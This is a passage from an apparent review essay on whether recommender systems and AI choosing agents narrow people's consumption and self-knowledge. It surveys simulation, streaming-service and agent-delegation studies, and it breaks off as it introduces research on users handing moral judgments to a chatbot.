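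The remedy also depends on whether tastes are fixed or grow slowly. If they are fixed, a few separate trials of many instruments will teach her a lot. If they grow slowly, she may need to hear one style twenty times, and an assistant that plays her one piece from each of twenty styles will mostly get low ratings. Both models can apply to the same person, since she may have some tastes she hasn't discovered and others she would have to develop.

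Knight's conclusions depend heavily on the rising part of the curve. Without it, the assistant would be right to drop choral music after a poor start, though it should still give favorites a rest. The music experiment with 50 one-minute samples found clear signs of boredom, but average ratings of unfamiliar styles fell from the beginning. That is weak evidence against Knight, because appreciation may take months or years to develop. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) also models musical taste as changing with each encounter, but this doesn't confirm the assumption.

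### Whether any data test the models

Della Lena and colleagues apply their method to 680 films and 121 actors, treating the world's audience as one consumer and box-office takings as a measure of its enjoyment. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok*, the estimated value of Leonardo DiCaprio fell and that of Samuel L. Jackson rose, although neither was in the film. The estimates were linked through chains of shared co-stars in earlier films. The exercise shows how the calculation works, but the researchers say it isn't evidence for the model.

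Knight's article reports no human data either, but other findings bear indirectly on his assumptions. Users in every experimental group of *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) were more likely to click on articles that were redundant and less diverse. This fits the idea that unfamiliar material gets a poor initial response, but a click doesn't show how much someone enjoyed an article. In a study of fan fiction reported in Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025), the community sought familiar material much more than novelty but reported enjoying novelty more. If the same is true of music, a platform that counts plays will underestimate how much people like unfamiliar music, even before their taste for it has had time to grow.

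Exposure itself can also raise engagement. In simulations from *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), users came to like items more just from seeing them, and this raised engagement most when the recommender stuck closely to its top predictions.

Salvador reports that Spotify tested a podcast recommender on millions of users in 2026 and increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. The tests didn't measure whether people were tired of their usual shows or grew to like the new ones.

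Knight predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will narrow recommendations and bore people faster than human curators do. Researchers could test this by comparing the two kinds of playlist, but they might have to follow listeners for years. The model by Della Lena and colleagues would be easier to test. Experimenters could play unfamiliar instruments to some people only in fixed pairs and to others one at a time. Everyone would then predict how much they would enjoy each instrument alone, and listen to it. If the model is right, people who heard only pairs should make worse predictions, even if they enjoyed the sessions just as much.

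## Whether recommenders narrow what people choose

If assistants fitted to known preferences give people fewer chances to try things, their users' choices should become less varied. Researchers have looked for this effect in simulations and in the records of Spotify, Netflix and other services, with mixed results. Most of these studies count what people chose, but one experiment with film recommendations also asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen.

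### The feedback loop

A recommender learns from choices that it has influenced. It suggests items and records what people pick, and its makers retrain it on those records, which changes what it suggests next.

Suppose a shop sells two albums, one jazz and one folk. Without recommendations, half the customers always buy jazz and half always buy folk. Jazz is slightly ahead by chance, and the shop's recommender suggests whichever album has sold more. If customers follow the suggestion half the time, the jazz fans still buy only jazz, but the folk fans now buy jazz half the time. Jazz rises from 50% of sales to 75%, and retraining the recommender on these sales reinforces the suggestion. The folk fans' choices have become more varied and more like the jazz fans' choices. The folk fans have also found out what they think of jazz, while the jazz fans have learned nothing about folk.

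Fleder and Hosanagar's 2009 model has a loop of this kind and gives the same result. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) studied a further problem, which they call algorithmic confounding. Such records don't show whether people bought jazz because they like it or because the system suggested it, and a system trained on them can't separate the two. The paper's title gives the result, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

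### Two years of simulated shopping

Newer simulations start from real records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories to simulate two more years of shopping. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose without it. The researchers varied how often customers used the list, from never to always, and retrained the recommender every month.

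The table shows how results for two of the seven recommenders tested changed as customers went from never using the list to always using it.

| | NeuMF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of one customer's purchases | down 35% | down 11% |
| Variety of total sales | little changed | down 28% |
| Overlap between customers' purchases | down by up to 33% | up by up to 110% |

Both systems made each customer spread her purchases more evenly, but only LightGCN made different customers' purchases more alike. It recommended nothing outside the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, a neural network that made the most accurate predictions, increased sales across the whole range. Neither system had much effect on the 10% of customers who bought least, perhaps because it had too little information about them.

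In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight recommenders, using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The results depended as much on the data as on the algorithm. On Amazon, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the inequality of total sales from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means one item gets everything, but the change on Last.fm was mild. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between people's choices on Amazon, while none raised it by more than about 15% on Last.fm. Individuals spread their choices only slightly more evenly on Amazon and much more evenly on Last.fm.

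How evenly a person spreads her choices is a poor measure of whether she tried anything new. These simulations measure evenness with the Gini coefficient, calculated only over the items she has chosen at least once. It is 0 if she chose them all equally often and rises the more she favors some over others. A listener who plays jazz eight times and folk and blues once each has a Gini of 0.47. If she plays jazz four times and the others three times each, it falls to 0.07 and her listening looks far more varied, although she has tried nothing new. If she instead keeps her old habits and tries one string quartet, it rises to 0.48 and her listening looks slightly less varied.

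With SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners similarly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, which Barlacchi and colleagues say is not genuine exploration. A simpler system, ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to appear together in people's records, brought new listeners to little-known artists.

### Results that come from the assumptions

The 2026 simulation also followed simulated people who kept using recommendations at the same rate. Their choices became less evenly spread month by month on both datasets, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the same narrowing happened at every rate they tested, including zero, where people never took a recommendation.

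The reason probably lies in how these people choose for themselves. Each draws up a list of items, 40% of them popular with everyone, 40% from her own past favorites and 20% new to her. She is then more likely to pick an item the higher it scores on

V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

where s is how often everyone has chosen the item, G is her own Gini coefficient, and λ gives rare items a small boost. The term c depends only on how active she is, so it doesn't affect which item she picks. If G is 0.5, an item with 1,000 sales gets 3.5 points from the second term and an item with 10 sales gets 1.2. The more uneven her past choices are, the larger G is and the more strongly hits attract her, with no recommender involved.

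This formula doesn't include how much she enjoys an item. It represents her tastes only through the list of past favorites, so she has no undiscovered preferences and can't learn anything about herself. The 2025 simulation uses the same formula, and Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that it omits price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty. These simulations are better evidence of how recommenders redistribute sales than of how they affect a curious person.

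Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, go further and prove that narrowing is inevitable in their model. They assume that people respond well to what they already like, and that each good response strengthens the taste behind it while each bad one weakens it. In the simplest version, where friends have no influence and every item belongs to one category, a user's taste for category k is multiplied in every round by

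1 + ηβ n_k / m

where η is how fast tastes change, β is how strongly people favor what they already like, and n_k / m is the category's share of the catalogue. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, and the catalogue is 60% jazz and 40% folk. If ηβ is 0.5, her taste for jazz grows by 30% a round and her taste for folk by 20%. After ten rounds, her taste for jazz is 2.2 times as strong.

The formula doesn't include how closely the system fits its suggestions to her, so her tastes would drift toward jazz in the same way if it recommended music at random. The proof therefore depends on how people's tastes respond to what they hear, and real listeners don't always respond in the way it requires. In the experiment with 50 one-minute samples, people tired of styles they had heard often.

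### Podcasts and playlists on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analyze a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in April and May 2019 with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each user saw ten recommended podcasts. For about half of the users, a neural network picked the podcasts, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Because every user got recommendations, the experiment compares personalized suggestions with popular ones.

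The personalized shelf led 36% more people to play at least one podcast. But those who did play podcasts chose from a narrower range of categories. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ s_c ln s_c

where s_c is the share of a person's plays in category c. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides her plays equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.5% lower with the personalized shelf. That comparison could mislead, because the shelf affected who became a podcast listener. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever shelf they saw, and got a drop of 11.3%.

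Across everyone, counting people who played nothing as 0, average breadth was 21% *higher* with the personalized shelf because more people tried podcasts at all. Both figures matter for self-knowledge. Someone who plays her first podcast learns something about whether she likes podcasts, but if she plays three about music instead of one each about music, crime and politics, she misses two chances to learn about her other tastes.

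The measure also depends on how podcasters label their shows. *World's Best Parents* has four category tags, so playing it once gives a listener a score of 1.39, while playing two shows with one tag each gives at most 0.69. Some of the drop may have come from people picking shows with fewer tags, and the researchers can't say how much.

The differences shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks is too short to show what years of personalized suggestions would do, especially because the shelf vanished as soon as a user played or followed any podcast.

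In a much larger study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined about 70 billion music plays by more than 100 million people over 28 days in July 2019. They compared music people chose for themselves, by searching or from their own collections, with music that reached them through radio stations and ready-made playlists.

To measure breadth, they used a kind of map of all songs, on which songs that people often put in the same playlist lie in similar directions. A person's score is the average similarity between the songs she played and the center of her listening, so a lower score means broader listening. She scores 1 if all her songs lie in the same direction, and about 0.71 if she plays two songs equally often and they lie at right angles. Unlike a count of songs, this measure distinguishes someone who plays two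 Beatles songs from someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

For the vast majority of people, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music from playlists and radio. The variety in people's listening was also fairly stable, with scores in July 2018 correlating at 0.72 with scores a month later and 0.56 with scores a year later. People whose listening became more varied over the year had shifted toward their own collections and away from playlists and radio.

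None of this shows that recommendations caused narrow listening. Someone may put on a piano jazz station because she wants two hours of piano jazz while she works, and search for music herself when she feels adventurous. Anderson and colleagues offer this as one explanation and say they cannot rule it out.

In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Nguyen and colleagues followed users of the film website MovieLens over time. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied, but the choices of users who took the recommendations narrowed less than those of users who ignored them. Users decided whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

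### Hits and the rest of the catalogue

Recommenders can also change which items become popular overall. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) ran a randomized experiment with an online retailer, comparing customers who saw recommendations with customers who didn't. According to Holtz and colleagues, recommendations left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or increased it, while total sales became more concentrated, the same pattern as in the example with two albums.

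Netflix seems to show the opposite. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, most of them Netflix employees, fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal to a viewer has three parts:

appeal = match with her tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + random variation

The model infers a viewer's tastes from everything she has watched so far. The researchers then calculated what people would have watched from a catalogue of about 7,000 titles if they had seen different recommendations from Netflix's.

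| Replacement for the current system | Change in viewing | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older method of personalization | −4% | +37.5% |

Concentration here is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, the same formula the music experiment applied to one person's styles. By this measure, the current system spreads viewing much more widely than a list of hits would, and almost as widely as random suggestions would. Moderately popular titles gained more from good targeting than the biggest hits or the most obscure titles did.

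The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some users certain kinds of title more often, with about a million people in each of eight groups. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts, which is good support for the model's short-term predictions. The model can't show what viewers' tastes would have been without years of Netflix recommendations, because it infers tastes from what people watched while using the service.

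It also doesn't show how varied any one person's viewing is. If half of viewers watched only thrillers and the other half only romances, total viewing would be spread across many titles even though each viewer's choices were narrow.

### What people expected of films they hadn't seen

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) collected data on users' beliefs through MovieLens, a free, noncommercial service that recommends films but doesn't show them. Two of the researchers had earlier called for such data.

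For each of 1,006 users, researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings on the site and divided them at random into three groups of 250. Films in the first group could appear in the site's recommendations and in surveys about what the user expected, films in the second could appear only in the surveys, and films in the third appeared in neither. Among the films that the experiment used and the ones matched with them, users watched 3.2% of the first group, 1.4% of the second and 1.2% of the third over about six months. Recommending a film therefore had an effect beyond reminding users that it existed.

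In surveys, the researchers asked users how they expected to rate a film and how sure they were, and converted the second answer into an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. When users were less sure, their ratings after watching the film differed more from their predictions.

On average, users' forecasts were neither too high nor too low. This appears to conflict with the fruit game, in which people undervalued what they hadn't tried. But researchers can check a forecast against a rating only if the user watches the film, so they miss many forecasts that are too low.

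Recommending a film had no effect on average uncertainty. It slightly reduced uncertainty among users who had been very unsure, by about 0.02 points for the most uncertain. A recommendation also raised the share of users who opened the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Users who opened the page became less uncertain by about 0.055 points.

Users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched, but not about films that resembled ones the site had recommended. These findings are correlational, since users chose what to watch, but they fit the idea that people learn their tastes from experience and that seeing a title on a list is a weak substitute.

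If so, recommendations can teach people most by getting them to watch films they are unsure about. Recommendations were least effective for these films. The published estimates imply that recommending a film a user expected to give 3.5 stars raised her chance of watching it by about 3 percentage points if she was completely sure of that rating, but by only about half a point if she was completely unsure. Users were already less likely to watch films they were unsure about, and recommendations widened the gap.

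Very unsure users also moved their expected ratings toward the site's prediction, by about 0.05 stars. They learned more about their own taste if the prediction was accurate, but otherwise they only adopted the site's mistake.

All the participants had already rated more than 100 films, so they may have had less to learn than most people. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), reports that recommendations shaped beliefs and viewing particularly among less experienced users. Recommenders might therefore help or mislead newcomers more than they do experienced users.

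### Why the findings differ

The table sets the main results side by side. A dash means that the study didn't measure the outcome.

| Study | What it compares | One person's breadth | Similarity between people, or concentration | Beliefs about untried items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon | Always or never following recommendations | More even | Depends on the algorithm | – |
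| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon and Last.fm | Always or never following recommendations | Slightly more even on Amazon, much more on Last.fm | People more alike on Amazon, little change on Last.fm | – |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalized or popular podcasts | Lower | People more different | – |
| Anderson and colleagues | Playlists and radio or own choices | Lower | – | – |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations or none | Same or higher | Sales more concentrated | – |
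| Zielnicki and colleagues | Current system or a list of hits | – | Viewing less concentrated | – |
| Aridor and colleagues | Recommended or similar films | – | – | Small changes, mainly when unsure |

The podcast experiment found less breadth and more difference between people, while the retail experiment found nearly the reverse. Both results can hold because the experiments used different baselines. If the jazz listener has never played a podcast and Spotify shows her the most popular ones, she may try a comedy, a murder case and a news program, as her neighbors do. If it shows her personalized ones, she may try three about music, which her neighbors don't. If it shows her nothing, she may try none. Personalized recommendations therefore make her podcast listening narrower than popular ones would, but broader than it would be with no recommendations.

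The studies also measure breadth differently. A shopper who buys several jazz albums instead of one has broadened their purchases if a study counts products, but not if it counts genres. Holtz and colleagues give this as one reason their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's, along with differences in algorithms and settings.

The second premise, that assistants offer fewer chances to try things, is best tested by comparing an assistant with what it replaces. Personalization may well reduce variety for people who would otherwise follow the charts, but a recommender can increase it for people who would otherwise keep buying what they know.

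### Who relies on recommendations

People with narrow tastes may use recommendations more because recommendations suit them. Suppose 50 curious listeners each play 12 styles of music and 50 timid ones each play 4. If 10 of the curious listeners and 40 of the timid ones rely on an assistant, its users play 5.6 styles on average and everyone else plays 10.4. The assistant would seem to nearly halve the number of styles people play, even though it hasn't changed anyone's listening.

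There is some evidence that this happens. In a randomized experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that recommendations were more effective for people with narrow listening habits, and that a close match with past listening mattered more to them than to people with broad habits. This can't explain why nearly everyone's own choices were more varied than their playlists, because that comparison is within each person's listening. It could explain part of any difference between heavy and light users. Selection can also make a recommender seem to broaden people's listening when it doesn't, as may happen if keen explorers are the first to use a playlist of new music.

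In the Netflix study, viewers who get a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than the average viewer would be without one. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51% of this difference to selection, meaning that those viewers were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% arises because Netflix picks viewers who respond especially strongly. Crediting the whole difference to the recommendation would overstate its effect by about a factor of two.

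### Trying things elsewhere

Someone whose assistant plays only piano jazz may make up for it by exploring more on her own. The third premise is that people don't do this, and the evidence on it is limited.

Spotify users who saw the personalized podcast shelf didn't seem to compensate by exploring more elsewhere in the app. Their plays from the home screen, where the shelf appeared, were 17.7% less varied than those of users who saw a shelf of popular podcasts, and their plays from search and their own libraries were 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues caution that each comparison includes only people who used that part of the app, so the comparisons don't establish cause. They also report that Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) found a similar effect on a news website, where personalization made people's reading less varied even in sections that weren't personalized.

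The Spotify users who broadened their listening over a year did so mainly through their own choices, which shows that a recommender doesn't prevent people from exploring for themselves, though they might have broadened sooner or further without one. Anderson and colleagues also cite work by Datta and colleagues, who tracked people across several music services and found that streaming increased the amount and variety of music they played. But streaming services also give people a huge catalogue, which alone might explain the increase.

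Participants in the MovieLens experiment reported the films they had watched anywhere, not only those recorded by a single platform. But they all kept getting recommendations, so the experiment can't show how many unfamiliar films they would have found on their own.

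## What happens when AI agents choose for people

When an AI agent makes the final choice, a listener who is tired of piano trios can't scroll past them, and she may never see what the agent passed over. Matz and colleagues ran the main study of how agents' choices differ from people's own. Its latest version has two experiments, and the results of the second partly contradict those of the first.

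### Pairs of Facebook pages

The first experiment used records from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered personality tests between 2007 and 2012 and stored users' profiles with their permission. Matz and colleagues took 1,000 US users who each followed at least 110 pages. They drew 100 of each user's pages at random, arranged them in 50 pairs, and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line summary of the user's status updates. The researchers dropped pairs when an agent failed to name either page, which left about 42 pairs per user.

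The researchers compared the chosen pages on three measures. The first was distinctiveness, which is lower when a set of pages is more popular. A set's popularity is the median number of followers of its pages. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers in these data and Edith Piaf's had 69. If a set contains these two pages and a third with 900 followers, its popularity is 900. If an agent replaces the third page with one that has 5,000 followers, popularity rises to 5,000 and distinctiveness falls.

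The second measure, topical breadth, is the entropy from the podcast experiment divided by its highest possible value:

H = −(Σ p_i log₂ p_i) / log₂ k

Here p_i is the share of chosen pages in category i, and k is the number of categories available. Suppose the available categories are music, sports, television and travel. If half the chosen pages are about music, a quarter about sports and a quarter about television, the sum is 1.5 and log₂ 4 is 2, so the score is 0.75. Equal shares of all four categories would score 1.

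The third measure is how much the chosen pages differ in their followers' personalities. Matz and colleagues averaged each page's follower scores on five personality traits, calculated the standard deviation of each trait across the chosen pages, and averaged the five results. If three pages have followers who average 2, 3 and 4 on extraversion, the standard deviation for that trait is 1. If it is 0.5 for each of the other four traits, the set scores (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. This measure was almost unrelated to topical breadth, so a set of pages can cover many topics and still appeal to one type of person.

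Both agents picked more popular pages than the human baseline. The personalized agent leaned toward popular pages less than the generic agent did, but its picks were narrower, both in topic and in the personalities they appealed to. According to Columbia Business School's summary, generic agents make people more alike and personalized agents make each person more predictable.

However, the human baseline was a random pick from each pair. The user had followed both pages but had never chosen between them, and she might also have picked the more popular one if asked. The second experiment, which compared people's own choices with random draws from a catalogue, suggests that she would have. People's choices were less distinctive than the random draws (d = 0.98) and less broad (d = 0.41 for topics), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation in scores (0.2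 is usually considered small and 0.8 large). Anyone who chooses by preference will look conventional and narrow compared with random picks, so the first experiment can't show that agents narrow people's choices. It does show that the two agents differ, because both faced the same pairs.

### Films, books and podcasts

In the second experiment, 348 people uploaded their ChatGPT histories and then chose films, books and podcasts for themselves. Each catalogue had 150 items, and participants picked about 12 from each, making 12,097 choices in all. GPT-5.2 turned each person's messages into a 20-line personality summary. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then acted as the agent and picked as many items as the person had.

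The researchers took popularity from outside sources, such as the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads. They measured topical breadth as before. Because they had no personality data for the audiences of these items, they used a language model to convert each item's description into a list of numbers and averaged the distances between all pairs of chosen items. Three films at distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 from one another would score 0.6. Matz and colleagues call this "psychological diversity", the name they also gave the personality measure, but it measures how much the descriptions differ, not who likes the items.

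Some agents received only the summary, some only the person's own picks from the same catalogue, and some both. Each type picked its items either all at once or one at a time. The table shows the difference (d) between each agent's choices and people's own. Negative numbers mean the agent scored lower.

| Agent's information | Picks made | Distinctiveness | Variety of descriptions | Topical breadth |
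|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generic) | At once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Summary | At once | +0.74 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Own picks | At once | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Both | At once | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| None (generic) | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| Summary | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Own picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.65 | −0.83 |

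The agents that picked everything at once don't fit the claim that AI makes people's choices both more conventional and narrower. The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose, but it also chose a broader range. The agent with a personality summary chose less popular items than people did. Its items had slightly more similar descriptions than people's, but covered topics just as evenly.

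Matz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which agents can increase distinctiveness or breadth but not both. But the agent that had both the summary and the person's picks was more distinctive than people, with no significant loss of breadth on either measure, as long as it picked everything at once.

One side of the trade-off matters more for self-knowledge than the other. Suppose our jazz listener wants 12 films. A generic agent might include a famous comedy, a famous thriller and a famous documentary that her neighbors have all seen. A personalized agent might include three little-known dramas about musicians. The second list is more distinctive, but the first could teach her more about her taste in films. But people in the fruit game often missed things because they rarely came across them, so an agent that finds obscure films could also help her.

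When people chose for themselves, the researchers also varied the order of the catalogue, which was random, based on general appeal, or personalized by GPT-5.2. The order hardly affected their choices. Of nine comparisons between orders, only one was statistically significant, with people choosing somewhat less distinctively from the personalized order than from the random one. The result suggests that people keep their own habits when they make the final choice, but participants could scroll through all 150 items, whereas few people ever reach the end of a streaming service's catalogue.

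### One choice after another

The agents that picked one item at a time chose more narrowly than those that picked everything at once, and the narrowing was greatest when the agent knew only what the person had already chosen from the same catalogue. Picking one item at a time may be closer to everyday use, since people are more likely to ask an agent for tonight's film than for the next 12.

The design of the experiment suggests why. An agent that writes a whole list has its earlier picks available, so it can add a comedy after six dramas. The generic agent that picked one item at a time had no record of its earlier picks, so it couldn't balance them. The agents that used a person's past choices did have a record of their picks, but the researchers added each new pick to the person's history as if the person had made it. If six of a listener's ten albums are piano jazz and her agent adds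 ten more piano jazz albums, her history becomes 80% piano jazz, although she chose only half the albums in it.

Matz and colleagues conclude that picking one at a time also increased the loss of distinctiveness, but their figures are mixed. Distinctiveness fell for the generic agent and the agent with a summary, rose for the agent that knew only past picks, and barely changed for the agent that had both.

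The large losses of breadth may also partly reflect the study's design. Agents that knew a person's picks were not allowed to repeat them, so the study compared her first dozen films with an agent's next dozen. Her own next dozen might also have been narrower, but she wasn't asked to choose one. In real use, she could tell the agent that she was sick of dramas, but the simulation didn't include such feedback. The personalized agents were also instructed to match the person's preferences, with no request for variety.

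### Whether the people would have learned less

Neither experiment tested whether agents keep people from discovering their tastes. In the first, users already followed every page, so an agent had nothing unfamiliar to offer or withhold. In the second, users did not spend months watching films an agent had picked. The researchers didn't ask people before or after the experiments to predict how much they would enjoy unfamiliar items, so they could not detect a change in how well people knew their own tastes.

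A follow-up could have some participants watch their own picks and others watch an agent's, then ask everyone to predict how they would rate films outside both lists. If agents harm self-knowledge, people who watched the agent's picks should make worse predictions. Without such data, breadth is only a rough indication of what people might learn.

Delegation could also remove a smaller source of learning, the act of choosing. Participants who chose for themselves could open an item and read about it. In the MovieLens experiment, users who opened a film's details page became more certain of how they would rate it. Someone who lets an agent pick may skip this step, even if the agent's list is as varied as her own would have been.

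The effect seems to depend on the person. Most personalized agents did not give more varied lists to people who had chosen more varied items themselves. Agents that had only a person's past picks were better at matching that person's variety, especially when they chose everything at once. But an agent with only the summary gave curious and timid people about equally varied lists, close to the human average, so it would tend to narrow the curious person's choices and widen the timid person's.

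### Similar answers for different users

Generic agents may favor hits because language models tend to give common answers. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz explains that the models predict the most likely next word, which she calls average by definition. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models also often gave strikingly similar answers. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that commercial models' answers on three standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity to the models' initial training on text and concludes that later training can amplify it but doesn't introduce it.

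In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the first result is weaker than it looks. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the paper's threshold for similarity. They did find a lot of repetition. For example, 80.5% of 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. But they could reliably make the answers more varied by changing the prompt.

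de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found that work people produce with AI is also more alike across users, with some signs that the effect lasts after they stop using it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper also covering 19 studies, reports a fairly small average effect (d = 0.33). All this is evidence of homogenization, which doesn't by itself reduce what a person learns about her own tastes.

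The options that all the models leave out may matter more for discovery. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) examined restaurant recommendations from five models for 304 US neighborhoods. Even when the models chose from a fixed list of real restaurants, they never recommended 41.5% of them, and all five overlooked nearly a fifth. A diner who switched between these assistants would still not hear about that last group. In a simulation of many people following the models' advice, however, customers moved away from mainstream options such as chains and fast food and toward independent restaurants.

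Shopping agents can be similarly selective. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that they often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. Updating a model could change which products it favored, and an item's position on the page also affected how likely the agent was to buy it. A shopper who relies on such an agent might try something new because a developer updated the model, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

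### How well an agent knows the person

The argument about preference-exploiting assistants depends on an agent knowing what a person already likes. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions, giving 164 outcomes to compare.

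Accuracy was one minus the average gap between a person's answer and her twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts such as age, education and politics, and 0.734 for models given no information about the person. The extra information improved predictions of how people differed from one another, but the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did.

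If agents that choose music behave similarly, one that seems to know our jazz listener may mostly be choosing what people like her typically enjoy. It could miss things she knows she loves and give her things she would never have picked. Some of those would be accidental experiments, but she might learn more about her demographic group's favorites than about her own.

Agents predict better when the new choices closely resemble the old ones. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's past choices, and another saw only the written instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. The agent that saw past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent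 that saw instructions predicted 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Just two past choices were as useful to the agent as a person's written instructions, even though people could look at all 13 of their choices while writing. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the full record of choices. So useful instructions were possible, but people had trouble writing them. When people had to pick which agent represented them better, they also did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

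These results concern self-knowledge more directly than the film lists. They suggest that people may not notice when an agent misrepresents them, at least in choices about risk. They don't show that delegation reduced anyone's self-knowledge, because participants wrote their instructions before an agent had done anything for them. A person may also know which lottery she wants when she sees it but be unable to state a general rule.

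Delegating to AI agents may preserve differences between people if they write the agents' instructions themselves. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), buyers and sellers wrote instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. The study looked at negotiated prices rather than tastes, but it gives some reason to doubt that delegation always makes people more alike.

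### Which choices people hand over

The agents in these experiments made every choice, but people outside the laboratory can make some themselves. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) declined to use any AI in 12% of cases when it would only advise them, and in 38% of cases when it would act for them.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks, from booking travel to support with emotional distress. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health matters. They were less willing to delegate a task when they thought handing it over would make it less fulfilling. In their written answers, they often wanted an agent to do much of the work while they made the final decision.

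If people treat music the same way, those who enjoy looking for it will keep looking, and those who let an agent choose will often be people who explored little anyway. Agents would then prevent fewer discoveries than the experiments imply. But the survey used hypothetical scenarios, and someone who says she would rather choose her own music may still let an agent do it after a long day at work.

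## Assistants in personal and moral decisions

People ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, whether they treated a friend badly and what to do with their lives. These conversations offer the most direct evidence on the fifth premise, that what is true of tastes is also true of values. An assistant could replace a person's judgment with its own, or repeat her current view back to her so that she never has to examine it.

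### Verdicts on request

The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who used language models to analyze about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

One paper calls a value judgment distorted if it doesn't match the values a person really holds. In one of its examples, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She has the facts right, but a conversation with an assistant pushes her toward putting economic needs above the environment, even though she doesn't believe they matter more.

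The researchers measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far users handed their moral judgments to the chatbot. They couldn't look for distortion itself because a transcript rarely shows a person's own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233. The table paraphrases examples from the instructions given to Opus.

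| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A user asks about leaving a partner who has different hobbies, and the chatbot asks what feels true to the user about the relationship. |
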